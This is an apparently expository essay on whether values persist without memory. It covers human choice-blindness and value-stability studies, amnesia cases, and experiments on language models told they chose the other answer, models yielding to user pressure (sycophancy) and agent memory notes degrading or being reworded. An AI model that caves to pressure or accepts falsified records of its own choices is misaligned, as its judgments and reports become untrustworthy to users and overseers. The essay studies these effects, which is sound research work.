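A vote draws on more of a person's identity than an opinion on a single policy does. During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*) gave 113 people a survey on twelve issues that divided the left and right coalitions. An experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet favouring the coalition each person opposed and stuck it over their answers. People corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers in front of them, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the other side.

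Participants whose answers had been altered shifted their voting intentions 15.9 millimetres towards the false total on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 1.7 millimetres in a group whose answers were unaltered. Hall and colleagues report that 48% were open to changing sides, but that figure includes people who were undecided throughout and people who moved from undecided to decided. About 29% left the side they had started on, with 10% crossing to the other coalition and 19% becoming undecided.

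A similar study before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off had a different result. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, altered the answers of 56 people in Buenos Aires, who noticed 40% of the changes they had to explain. Nobody who had started with a candidate switched, though about five people would have at the Swedish rate of 10%. In an online version, which 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, against 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The online version was a weaker test, because people were given a false total, supposedly calculated by an algorithm, and couldn't see where it came from.

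The Argentines who stuck with their candidate mentioned strong feelings against the other party, or said the survey had missed what they really cared about. In Sweden, about half of those who weren't influenced cited their ideology or past votes. A false record of a few opinions has to compete with everything else people know about themselves. A forged letter showing that the accountant had signed the figures would have to compete with ten years of memories of refusing.

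Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't ask to change them. They suggest that people detect the swap unconsciously. A simpler explanation may be that the software always moved altered answers close to the midpoint, and people may feel less sure of an opinion that looks lukewarm.

### Telling a model it chose the other answer

A language model can read a record of its earlier choice in its context, though it can't remember the choice as a person does. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether models notice when someone misreports that choice. Wu first asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot responses, as developers do when collecting preferences to train models, and then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

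Fifteen models then did a similar task with 200 pairs of responses. Each model picked a response and explained why. Wu's next message began "Great, so you preferred", named the response the model had not picked, and asked the model to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 first argued that response A was "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused and clear after the false statement.

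Most models did far better than people, but their task was easier because their first answer was still in the context, word for word, while people had to rely on memory.

Wu therefore ran another version in which the first answer contained only the label of the chosen response, with no reasoning. Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every false statement, and in one model acceptance fell. The reasoning probably helped because a paragraph on why B is better plainly contradicts "you preferred A", and a model can detect the contradiction by comparing the two texts. Without the paragraph, the model has to rely on a single letter or compare the responses again. Wu infers that some models had been matching text superficially, while others went back to the responses.

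But the letter was still in the context. A model that accepted the false statement might have failed to use the letter, or might have detected the mismatch and agreed with the user anyway. The replies don't show which happened.

Giving in to open pressure, which researchers call sycophancy, is a separate problem. In another condition, Wu correctly described the model's choice, then said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Accurate notes about its choices therefore don't protect an agent against a user who argues with it.

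### Models' attachment to their own answers

Models can also change their answers too rarely. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), the model Gemma 3 12B answered two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. It then answered again after receiving advice that supposedly came from another model. Sometimes the first answer was visible, and sometimes the researchers replaced it with "xx". In a further experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first.

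| Situation | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer, all kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Own answer, opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

When Gemma could see its own answer and the advice didn't oppose it, it never changed that answer. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it had received no new information about the city. Gemma's attachment to the answer disappeared when the prompt attributed it to another model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their answers when they could see them.

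Kumaran and colleagues checked whether Gemma was merely copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always gets right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own. So it was still using the question, and it could usually reject a false record when the answer was easy to check.

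Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's changes in confidence were on average 2.58 times as large as they should have been under Bayes' rule. In the example, a change that large would lower the model's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. These two tendencies have opposite effects, so whether a model keeps an old choice depends on whether it can see the choice, whether it treats the choice as its own, and whether anyone disagrees.

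These were questions of fact, and preferring one's own earlier answer is irrational only if that answer contains no extra information. An agent's notes often contain some. If an agent spent two hours in an earlier session finding out that a shortcut corrupts files, and later reads its note "I decided against the shortcut", it has good reason to rely on the note without repeating the work.

### Essays that change the writer's opinion

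PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* describes experiments in which Steven Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. GPT-4o rated Putin more positively after a favourable essay and more negatively after a critical one, even though it had been told not to base the ratings on the essay. The shifts were larger when the prompt made it seem that GPT-4o had chosen which essay to write.

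Dissonance theory predicts that people who write against their own view will change their attitude to match, and will change it more if they felt free to refuse. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) tested this with many other laboratories in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. A later analysis plan, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, reports that their data set covered 3,822 people in 18 countries. According to a summary in *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*, *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024), attitudes changed more after an essay against one's own view than after a neutral essay, but a greater sense of choice made no significant difference.

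Choice matters because it distinguishes dissonance from simpler explanations, such as people finding their own arguments persuasive. GPT-4o's responses to choice fit the textbook account of human behavior more closely than people's responses did. Its training text presumably contains many descriptions of the classic experiments, so it may have reproduced the reported result.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues object to the idea that GPT-4o's behaviour shows something like a human self. They argue that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically affect a model's responses, and that this can be explained without anything like a self. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had said only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and had denied that this shows sentience.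 They also offer new data against the view that the results are merely effects of context.

Whichever side is right, text a model has written can change the opinion it gives next. The Gemma results suggest that wording about ownership can matter too, though a model could have learned to respond to such wording without having a self. People in the Lund study retained part of the change for a week, but an agent usually has to write something down for a change to outlast the session.

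### What a note could do to the agent that reads it

The agent that ran the slow tests wrote "I refused the shortcut" in its notes. Because the note is true and in the first person, the results with Gemma suggest that reading it will make the agent more likely to refuse again. But the first refusal may have been partly luck, because models usually generate text with some randomness, so this effect may not mean that a value has become more stable.

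For example, suppose an agent without notes refuses the shortcut 60% of the time, and a note about its last choice makes it repeat that choice 90% of the time. Out of 100 copies, 60 refuse in the first session and 40 take the shortcut. In the second session, 54 of the first group and 4 of the second refuse, for a total of 58. A developer who looked only at the average would think the notes had almost no effect. But each copy now repeats its first choice 90% of the time, compared with 52% without notes (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). True notes can therefore make each agent more consistent, while chance still determines which choice it repeats.

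A false note would be harder to catch than Wu's false statements. Wu's models could compare the statement with their original answer, but an agent in a new session may have only the note. It can still check whether the note fits what it would do now, as Gemma did with the even numbers. This works when the right answer is obvious, but less well for a close choice between accuracy and speed, where the agent might plausibly have chosen either. People, too, missed false records more often when their opinions were weak. Keeping the original reasoning beside the note would give the agent more to check it against, and this made a large difference to some of Wu's models.

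Rewording an agent's note about a past choice can change the recorded reason without changing the recorded choice. "I refused because accuracy matters more than speed" might become "I refused because the client was important". The refusal is consistent with both reasons, so the agent is unlikely to notice the change. But the two reasons lead to different choices when the next client is a small one.

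Even the reason a model first gave for a choice may be wrong. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a model is told to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10, replies only "DONE", and is later asked for the number. If the experimenter removes all randomness up to that question and repeats the game, the model is in the same state each time before it answers, but its answers can still differ, so it can't have settled on a number in advance. Shkolnikov likewise argues that an explanation a model gives after a choice isn't evidence that the reason was there before it.

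The agent may therefore have run the slow tests because its instructions happened to mention them, and added the sentence about accuracy because it sounded right. If the agent reads that sentence in later sessions and acts on it, the note will have led it to start putting accuracy ahead of speed, a preference it didn't have when it wrote the note.

The strength of these effects in current agents is uncertain. Wu's fifteen models, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o all date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the tests involved a single conversation about facts or the quality of a response. Developers could most directly use the result about attribution. If a note said "an earlier session refused the shortcut" instead of "I refused the shortcut", the agent might judge the old choice more on its merits, but it might also lose some of the steadiness the note was supposed to provide.

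## How stable human values are, and whether they need memory

The experiments on choice mostly followed weak preferences for minutes or weeks. In panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly over many years, people largely keep their values through much of adult life, with slow shifts that are biggest in early adulthood. It is harder to establish whether this stability depends on remembering particular events. The best evidence comes from a few patients who lost those memories and then described their own characters.

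### What the long surveys found

The twelve-year Dutch study asked people to rate 36 goals and qualities, such as "an exciting life" and "sincere and truthful". Leijen and colleagues combined the ratings into nine of Schwartz's values. The rank-order correlation between 2008 and 2020 averaged 0.44, ranging from 0.38 for power to 0.48 for self-direction. If one of two participants cared more about security than the other in 2008, a correlation of 0.44 means there is about a 65% chance that the same person still did in 2020, compared with 50% by pure chance. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

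Much of the reshuffling comes from noisy answers, since even answers given one year apart correlated at only 0.53. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53, the same rough correction as for the life stories, gives 0.83, or about an 81% chance of keeping the order. This is probably a little too high, because some people's values really change within a year.

Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked the nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The two rankings correlated at 0.61 on average, and the average was lowest (0.48) among people who were 16 to 28 at the start. People varied widely, with a quarter scoring below 0.47 and a quarter above 0.84. The overall average overstates how much people keep a ranking of their own. Most people put caring for others near the top and power near the bottom, so one participant's 2008 answers would probably predict a stranger's 2020 answers to some extent.

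Other studies combine Schwartz's values into four groups. Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition, and its opposite, openness to change, covers independence, excitement and pleasure. Self-transcendence is care for other people and the wider world, and its opposite, self-enhancement, is the pursuit of success and power.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The participants' values seemed to be settling, since they correlated more strongly over the second four years than over the first.

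In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used two German panels. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. The other sampled the general population from 1990 to 2016, starting at an average age of 21, but only 22% of its 7,833 participants gave answers spanning the whole period.

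| Study | People | Time between surveys | Rank-order correlation | Became more important | Became less important |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people | 12 years | 0.44 | Universalism, security, self-direction | Stimulation, power |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 young adults | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 | Conservation, self-transcendence, power | Achievement |
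| Smallenbroek and colleagues, activists | 242 Germans | 3–4 years | 0.48–0.69 | Conservation, self-transcendence | Self-enhancement |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues, general population | 7,833 Germans | 2–9 years | 0.32–0.72 | Conservation, self-transcendence | Self-enhancement, openness to change |

In most of these samples, people came to care more about others and about security, and less about getting ahead, though Vecchione's young adults came to value power more. Some of the German trend may reflect people's circumstances. The general-population survey measured "conservation" by how important people considered a happy partnership and having children, so a man who became a father at 30 could score higher without caring any more about tradition.

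### Why researchers disagree about "stable"

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from fairly similar figures. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* quotes Vecchione's team as finding "substantial stability" in young adults. Smallenbroek and colleagues write that, in their view, their own results do not mean that values remain stable in adulthood.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as stability. Smallenbroek and colleagues argue against the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and others, who held that people's values settle in their formative years and that a society's values then change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Any reliable trend after about age 25, even a small one, counts against that view. The largest average change among the activists was in conservation, which rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale over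 18 years. A shared drift like this needn't lower rank-order stability.

Smallenbroek and colleagues also point out that over 40% of the variation in the activists' ratings was within individuals, as was about half in the general population. But those shares include the random fluctuation in people's answers that also complicated the political panels. Steady trends in individuals accounted for only about 3% to 6% of the variation among the activists and 5% to 10% in the general population. These figures probably understate real change, since they leave out people whose values shifted, for example after a divorce, and later shifted back. The true amount must lie between the trend figures and the total variation within individuals.

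Researchers using the Dutch panel also disagree about whether older people's values differ from younger people's because they have aged or because they belong to another generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed eleven years of the same survey. Leijen's team had used only the 1,599 people who answered every time, about a quarter of the original sample. Smallenbroek and Stanciu worried that these people might have unusual values, so they included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, who answered three times on average.

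The two teams found similar differences between age groups for most values, but Leijen and colleagues attributed them mainly to generation, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu mainly to age. Neither team can settle which explanation is right, because a person's age is the year of the survey minus their year of birth. Someone who was 60 in 2008 was both older than a 30-year-old and born 30 years earlier, and the studies' eleven or twelve years of data are too few to follow the 30-year-old to 60. Smallenbroek and Stanciu did find that universalism, concern for the welfare of all people and nature, rose within individuals at every age by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over the study.

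The accountant's values could therefore have changed modestly in the ten years since she resigned, but a complete reversal would be unusual. The surveys record what people say is important to them, though, not what they would give up for it. She might rate honesty as highly as before and still give way to a client she once would have refused.

### Judging oneself without memories of events

The life stories in the Frankfurt project changed more than these values did, but the two measures are too different to compare closely. A better test of whether values need episodic memory would be to study people who have lost it. Psychologists have mostly asked such patients the related question of what kind of person they are.

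*Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., a student who temporarily lost part of her memory after a head injury. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews her case along with several others. Five days after the injury, W.J. could recall no events from the previous six months, her first at university, but she could still rate how well a list of traits described her during that time. Three weeks later, when her memories had returned, she repeated the ratings, and the two sets agreed.

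Rathbone (2009) notes that W.J. may have relied on older memories, which the injury had spared. That can't be the whole explanation, because her ratings of herself at university only weakly matched her ratings of herself at high school. If she had been describing herself as she remembered being in high school, the two sets of ratings should have been much closer.

The case of D.B. rules out older memories as the source of a person's knowledge of their own traits. Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides (2002), in *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self*, tested this 79-year-old man after a cardiac arrest had cut off oxygen to his brain. He could not recall anything he had ever done. *Sameness and the self* reports that he rated his own traits twice, and that his daughter, who lived with him, rated him on the same list. His two sets of ratings were consistent with each other and with hers.

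D.B. had also forgotten many ordinary facts. He didn't know the year of his birth or the names of his childhood friends, and he thought the British had discovered America in 1812. His ratings of his daughter's traits didn't match her own. Despite these losses, he could still judge his own character.

K.C. lost all his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident in 1981, and his personality also changed. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Social Glue*, describe him as reserved and tranquil, where he had once been a thrill-seeking extrovert. More than ten years after the accident, Endel Tulving asked K.C. and his mother to rate K.C.'s traits. K.C.'s ratings resembled his mother's ratings of him as he was then, not as he had been before the accident. So he knew what his new personality was like, even though he couldn't remember ever showing it.

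Tulving concluded that K.C. had learned general facts about his new self. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest another possibility, which they call introspective computation. A person judges whether he is cautious by imagining a risky situation and noticing how he feels inclined to act, so he needs no stored information about himself. If the accountant forgot both the meeting and her reputation for honesty, she could still imagine a manager asking her to sign false figures and notice that she wanted to refuse. The idea is plausible, but Juskenaite and colleagues say that nobody has tested it directly in patients with amnesia.

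Other patients' descriptions of themselves seem to be out of date. *Who Are You?* reports on seven people with severe amnesia who rated their personalities repeatedly over a year. Their answers were stable but differed from their caregivers' ratings. The gap narrowed when the caregivers rated what the patients had been like in the past, which suggests that the patients were describing who they used to be. K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, likewise described herself as her family said she had been before the illness, though her behaviour had changed. A self-description can therefore stay the same because the person hasn't changed, or because the person no longer updates it. Asking the patient again can't show which is true, so the comparison with relatives matters more than the consistency of the ratings.

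### When the damage goes beyond memory

The clearest evidence that memories of events do support self-knowledge comes from S.G., an Italian painter who had a heart attack at 43, followed by cardiac arrest.

 

*Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes a man who lost almost all memory of events from before his cardiac arrest but could still learn new things. He soon relearned that he was married with two daughters. Basketball had been his lifelong passion, and he still knew the rules, but he talked about the game as if it had nothing to do with him. He called himself "a new me".

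Stendardi and colleagues asked S.G. whether adjectives described him or a famous television presenter, and later tested which adjectives he recognised. People normally remember words better when they have applied them to themselves, presumably because they can connect them to a rich picture of who they are. Ten healthy men showed this advantage, but S.G. didn't. He was also less certain about his own traits, averaging 2.50 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.12 for the healthy men.

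S.G.'s uncertainty might mean that losing his past weakened his sense of who he was. But M.R., a stroke patient who still remembered his past, was about as uncertain (2.56, against 3.13 for healthy men of his age). M.R.'s stroke had damaged the insula, a brain region involved in reflecting on oneself, and S.G.'s uncertainty could also come from damage outside the areas that store memories. S.G.'s scans showed shrinkage in several regions, including, by a more lenient statistical standard, one that people use both to recall their lives and to think about their own traits. M.R. kept the usual advantage for words about himself, so S.G.'s lack of it is better evidence for a role of memory than his uncertainty is.

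The cause of K.C.'s personality change is unclear for the same reason. His accident destroyed most of the hippocampus on both sides, which explains the amnesia, but it also damaged the amygdala, which is important for fear and other emotions. He might have become reserved because he couldn't remember his adventures, because danger no longer excited him, or because living with severe amnesia is frightening and tiring. D.A., another patient whom Davidson and colleagues describe, developed amnesia after a brain infection and remained warm and gregarious. So severe memory loss doesn't always change someone's personality, though we can't tell from one patient how often it does.

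The same problem affects the cases in which little changed. D.B. may have kept an accurate view of himself because some other part of his brain escaped damage. Injuries don't remove one kind of memory and leave everything else intact, and there are too few patients to separate the effects statistically.

### What families notice in dementia

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 relatives and friends, mostly spouses, of people with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease typically damages memory, while frontotemporal dementia often makes people dishonest, unfeeling or socially inappropriate. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement, served as a comparison.

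| Average answer | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1–5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1–4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Illness impairs daily life (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The three diseases disrupted daily life to a similar degree, but families of people with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to feel they had lost the person they knew. Respondents also rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on traits less tied to morality, such as curiosity and humour. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each change predicted the sense that the patient was a different person, holding the others constant. Moral change had a coefficient of 0.73, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in moral change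 was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect.

Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients, moral change was still the only reliable predictor. The estimate for memory loss was 0.28, but the sample was too small to distinguish that from zero, so a moderate effect remains possible. The same respondents judged both the moral changes and the patient's identity. A woman whose husband has become cruel may call him a stranger because he has hurt her, and then rate his honesty and loyalty lower too.

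The study measures how patients seem to others, not what they value. It is relevant to values because moral conduct and memory can deteriorate separately. According to Juskenaite and colleagues, people in the early stages of frontotemporal dementia have no major memory impairment, yet are usually unaware of dramatic changes in their own personality. If the accountant developed the disease, she might remember the meeting and describe herself as honest while cheating her clients, and a values questionnaire might not reveal the problem. It would be harder to tell whether she had stopped valuing honesty or had lost the self-control to act on it.

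### Knowing one's traits is not the same as having values

The patient studies mostly concern traits. D.B.'s ratings don't show what he thought important or what he would have sacrificed for it. None of these studies gave an amnesic patient a values questionnaire or a choice that required sacrificing one value for another, and such direct evidence is scarce.

S.G.'s tests come closest. Stendardi and colleagues also asked him how important it was to him to have, or not have, each trait. He averaged 2.62 on the four-point scale, compared with 3.09 for the healthy men. With one patient and ten comparisons, the difference wasn't statistically reliable, but it is large enough that we can't claim nothing had changed. Schwartz's definition also requires knowing which traits he would put first in a conflict, and rating them one at a time doesn't show that.

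The amnesia research makes it likely that people can know what they are like without remembering events. It makes it plausible that they can keep their values too, because values also seem to be general and not tied to particular occasions. To test whether they do, researchers would have to have patients such as D.B. choose between money and honesty on several occasions, and compare them with patients who have similar damage but intact memories of their lives.

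### What else could keep values steady

General self-knowledge is one candidate. The accountant could forget the meeting and still believe "I put honesty first", and that belief might guide her next decision. D.B.'s case suggests such knowledge can be very resilient, but K.R.'s suggests it can outlast the behaviour it describes. The belief alone may therefore not be enough.

Habits and learned feelings may affect what people do more than memories of events. Davidson and colleagues cite studies in which amnesic patients learned to associate new people with good or bad outcomes, and seemed to grow more comfortable with people and things they met repeatedly. Experience can apparently shape what someone likes or avoids without leaving a memory of the events. After twenty years of checking figures, an accountant may feel uneasy about a false one before she can think of a reason. The same kind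 of learning could also change her values without her remembering how.

Temperament is partly inherited, and it could help explain why people keep their positions relative to one another for years. It explains less well why many people's values shift in the same direction in early adulthood. Lake and colleagues found that important values are more stable than unimportant ones, while strong traits are no more stable than weak ones, which also suggests that something besides temperament helps keep values stable.

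Some of that support probably comes from relationships and institutions. Smallenbroek and Stanciu draw on a theory that people's values change as they commit to social roles, such as partner, parent or colleague. They found that values changed fastest in early adulthood, when Dutch people typically form partnerships and start families. The wider economy also seemed to matter, since people gave universalism less relative importance when unemployment was higher. If new surroundings can change people's values, stable surroundings may help keep those values stable. The surveys can't show how much, because people also choose partners and jobs that suit the values they already have.

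Amnesic patients often spend their lives among the same few people. About 80% of the close relationships of two patients, K.C. and D.A., were with immediate family, compared with 49% for healthy men of similar age, and between them they had made one close friend since their injuries. Their relatives remember what they used to care about and can remind them of it, or just expect them to still care about it. Even if tests showed that such patients had kept their values, those values might still depend partly on the memories of the people around them.

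## What happens when an AI agent reads and rewrites a note

Relatives can remind an amnesic patient such as K.C. of what he used to care about. An AI agent with frozen weights depends on text for these reminders, such as its own note "I refused the shortcut because accuracy matters more than speed." The agent can read the note without changing it, because changing the stored text takes a separate write. Developers decide when writes happen and whether the old version is kept.

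### Three ways to store the note

In an append-only log, the software adds new entries at the end and never alters old ones. Fifty sessions later, the agent's sentence is still there word for word. If the agent took the shortcut in session 20, the log contains that too, so a reader can see the conflict. But the log eventually outgrows the context window, and the agent then has to either load only some entries or condense them.

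After each session, a language model reads the current summary and the record of that session, then replaces the old summary with a new one. This keeps the summary short, but it can lose details. The summary might be "Refused a shortcut; prefers accuracy to speed" after ten sessions and "Works carefully" after thirty. Someone who saw only the last version couldn't tell that the agent had preferred accuracy to speed.

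Many systems revise individual notes instead of one summary. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In Mem0, a model compares each new fact with similar stored notes, then adds a note, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. In A-Mem, a model revises the descriptions and keywords of the notes most similar to each new one. Both systems rewrite notes when new information arrives, but retrieving a note does not change it.

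When Song and colleagues' own system, REALM, retrieves notes and uses them together, it changes the strength of the links between them but not their wording.

### REALM and the links between notes

REALM stores notes as points in a network. Each link between two notes has a type (such as "causal"), a short description and a weight of up to 1. For example, the note about refusing the shortcut might link to another note, "Skipping the slow tests once let a payroll error through."

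Suppose a user asks whether to skip the tests this time. REALM searches for notes that match the question, follows links from those notes to others, ranks everything it has found and gives the model up to ten notes. After the model answers, a further step reviews the links among the retrieved notes. A language model may add a link, strengthen one or weaken one, and it gives its confidence in each change as a number from 0 to 1. Its instructions forbid it to delete links or edit notes. The software then calculates:

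new weight = old weight + confidence × step

The step is 1 − old weight for strengthening and minimum weight − old weight for weakening. For a new link, the old weight is zero and the step is 0.8. The software keeps every result between the minimum weight and 1. The table assumes a minimum weight of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.6.

| Change | Calculation | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a link of 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.80 |
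| Strengthen it again | 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Weaken a link of 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Weaken it again | 0.26 − 0.6 × 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Add a link | 0 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |

Each change covers 60% of the remaining distance to the limit, so repeated changes get smaller. Song and colleagues argue that this protects the network from being thrown off by a single retrieval. That holds only when the model's confidence is modest. At a confidence of 1, a single judgement sends a link straight to 1 or to the minimum. (In their appendix, they give a slightly different rule, in which weakened links move towards zero.)

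A weak link can keep a note from reaching the model. REALM scores a linked note by the link's weight and by how well the link's description and the note match the question. Suppose both match scores are 0.5. With the settings Song and colleagues used, the note about the shortcut scores about 0.60 if its link has a weight of 0.80, and about 0.39 if the weight is 0.16. If ten other notes score 0.5, the agent's old reason reaches the model only in the first case, although the stored sentence is the same in both. But a direct search can find a note with weak links. On one of the two benchmarks Song and colleagues used, direct search alone found about 85% of the evidence behind correct answers.

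The resemblance to reconsolidation is loose. In animals and people, recall seems to make a memory changeable mainly when something surprising happens, whereas REALM reviews the links after every question. A drug given after a reminder can also weaken a rat's fear itself, while REALM's review never changes a note. REALM strengthens links through use, which is closer to retrieval practice. It can still rewrite a note by merging in new information about the same event. According to the merging instructions, a wrong merge can permanently lose information, so the model should add a separate note when in doubt.

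Song and colleagues tested REALM on questions about long past conversations, using the small model GPT-4o-mini both to answer and to grade. REALM answered 75.97% correctly on the LoCoMo benchmark, against 68.80% for the best rival, and 65.11% on LongMemEval, against 63.80%. Without the review of links, which is the part modelled on reconsolidation, it scored 73.96% and 62.98%. The review therefore adds about two points on each benchmark, and most of the lead on LoCoMo comes from the rest of the design.

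On LongMemEval, REALM would have come second without the link review, but this result probably overstates how much the review helps. The benchmark has only one question for each set of conversations, which leaves no history of use to learn from. Song and colleagues therefore had models write one to six practice questions based on the session that contained the answer. These questions strengthened links in the right place, which ordinary users' questions wouldn't do as reliably.

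### What repeated rewriting does to useful notes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens to notes when a model keeps revising them. The notes were lessons about how to do a task, drawn from good experiences such as correct solutions. In one set of simulated household chores, the researchers changed only the schedule. A model either wrote its lessons in one pass over all the experiences or worked through the same experiences in batches, revising the lessons each time. Agents using the batch-by-batch lessons scored 17 to 38 points lower.

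The clearest test used 19 puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 with no memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them. When it processed all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) by the tenth round.

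Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-5.4 "fails on 54%" of these puzzles. Elsewhere, they give 54% as its accuracy, which makes the failure rate about 46%. Their chart shows 52.6% accuracy, which also supports the lower failure rate.

They also ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. They put more emphasis on the number of puzzles solved at least once in ten runs, which fell from all 33 without memory to 20 after ten rounds of lessons. This comparison exaggerates the damage if, as seems likely, they chose the 33 puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved each at least once in those same runs without memory. A model that solves a puzzle one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so ten fresh runs without memory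 would probably miss some puzzles too. The fall in average accuracy from 55.1% to 38.5% doesn't have this problem, and it is about three times the usual variation between runs.

A capable agent might do better if it could decide what to keep. Zhang and colleagues ran a coding agent on four models and let it inspect, revise and delete its own notes freely. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

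| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models' scores rose and then fell. Zhang and colleagues describe every model as falling to or below its no-memory score, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its own, so its notes were still helping. Some of the decline may be chance, since the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one and later scores tend to be lower. That effect wouldn't explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below their no-memory scores, but that gap is only five puzzles if the test had 50, as the even-numbered scores suggest.

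To find out which part of the process caused the harm, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same stream of puzzles but restricted what it could do with its lessons.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

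Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step. Forbidding rewriting while still allowing deletion added about 21 points. But when GPT-5.4 could only add lessons, hiding the old ones added 20 points, so old lessons seem to have done almost as much harm by influencing new ones as rewriting did. Even the best set of lessons did worse than the raw records, because a model loses some information when it first turns a record into a lesson.

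In *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web page about the study, Zhang attributes the decline to how models write. A model produces text that is likely given what it has just read, so a summary tends to lose unusual details first. The model then writes the next summary from that text as if it were fact. One lesson, about recolouring the largest object in a grid, at first mentioned "max size". Fifty rounds later, it referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a solver could no longer tell which attribute to use.

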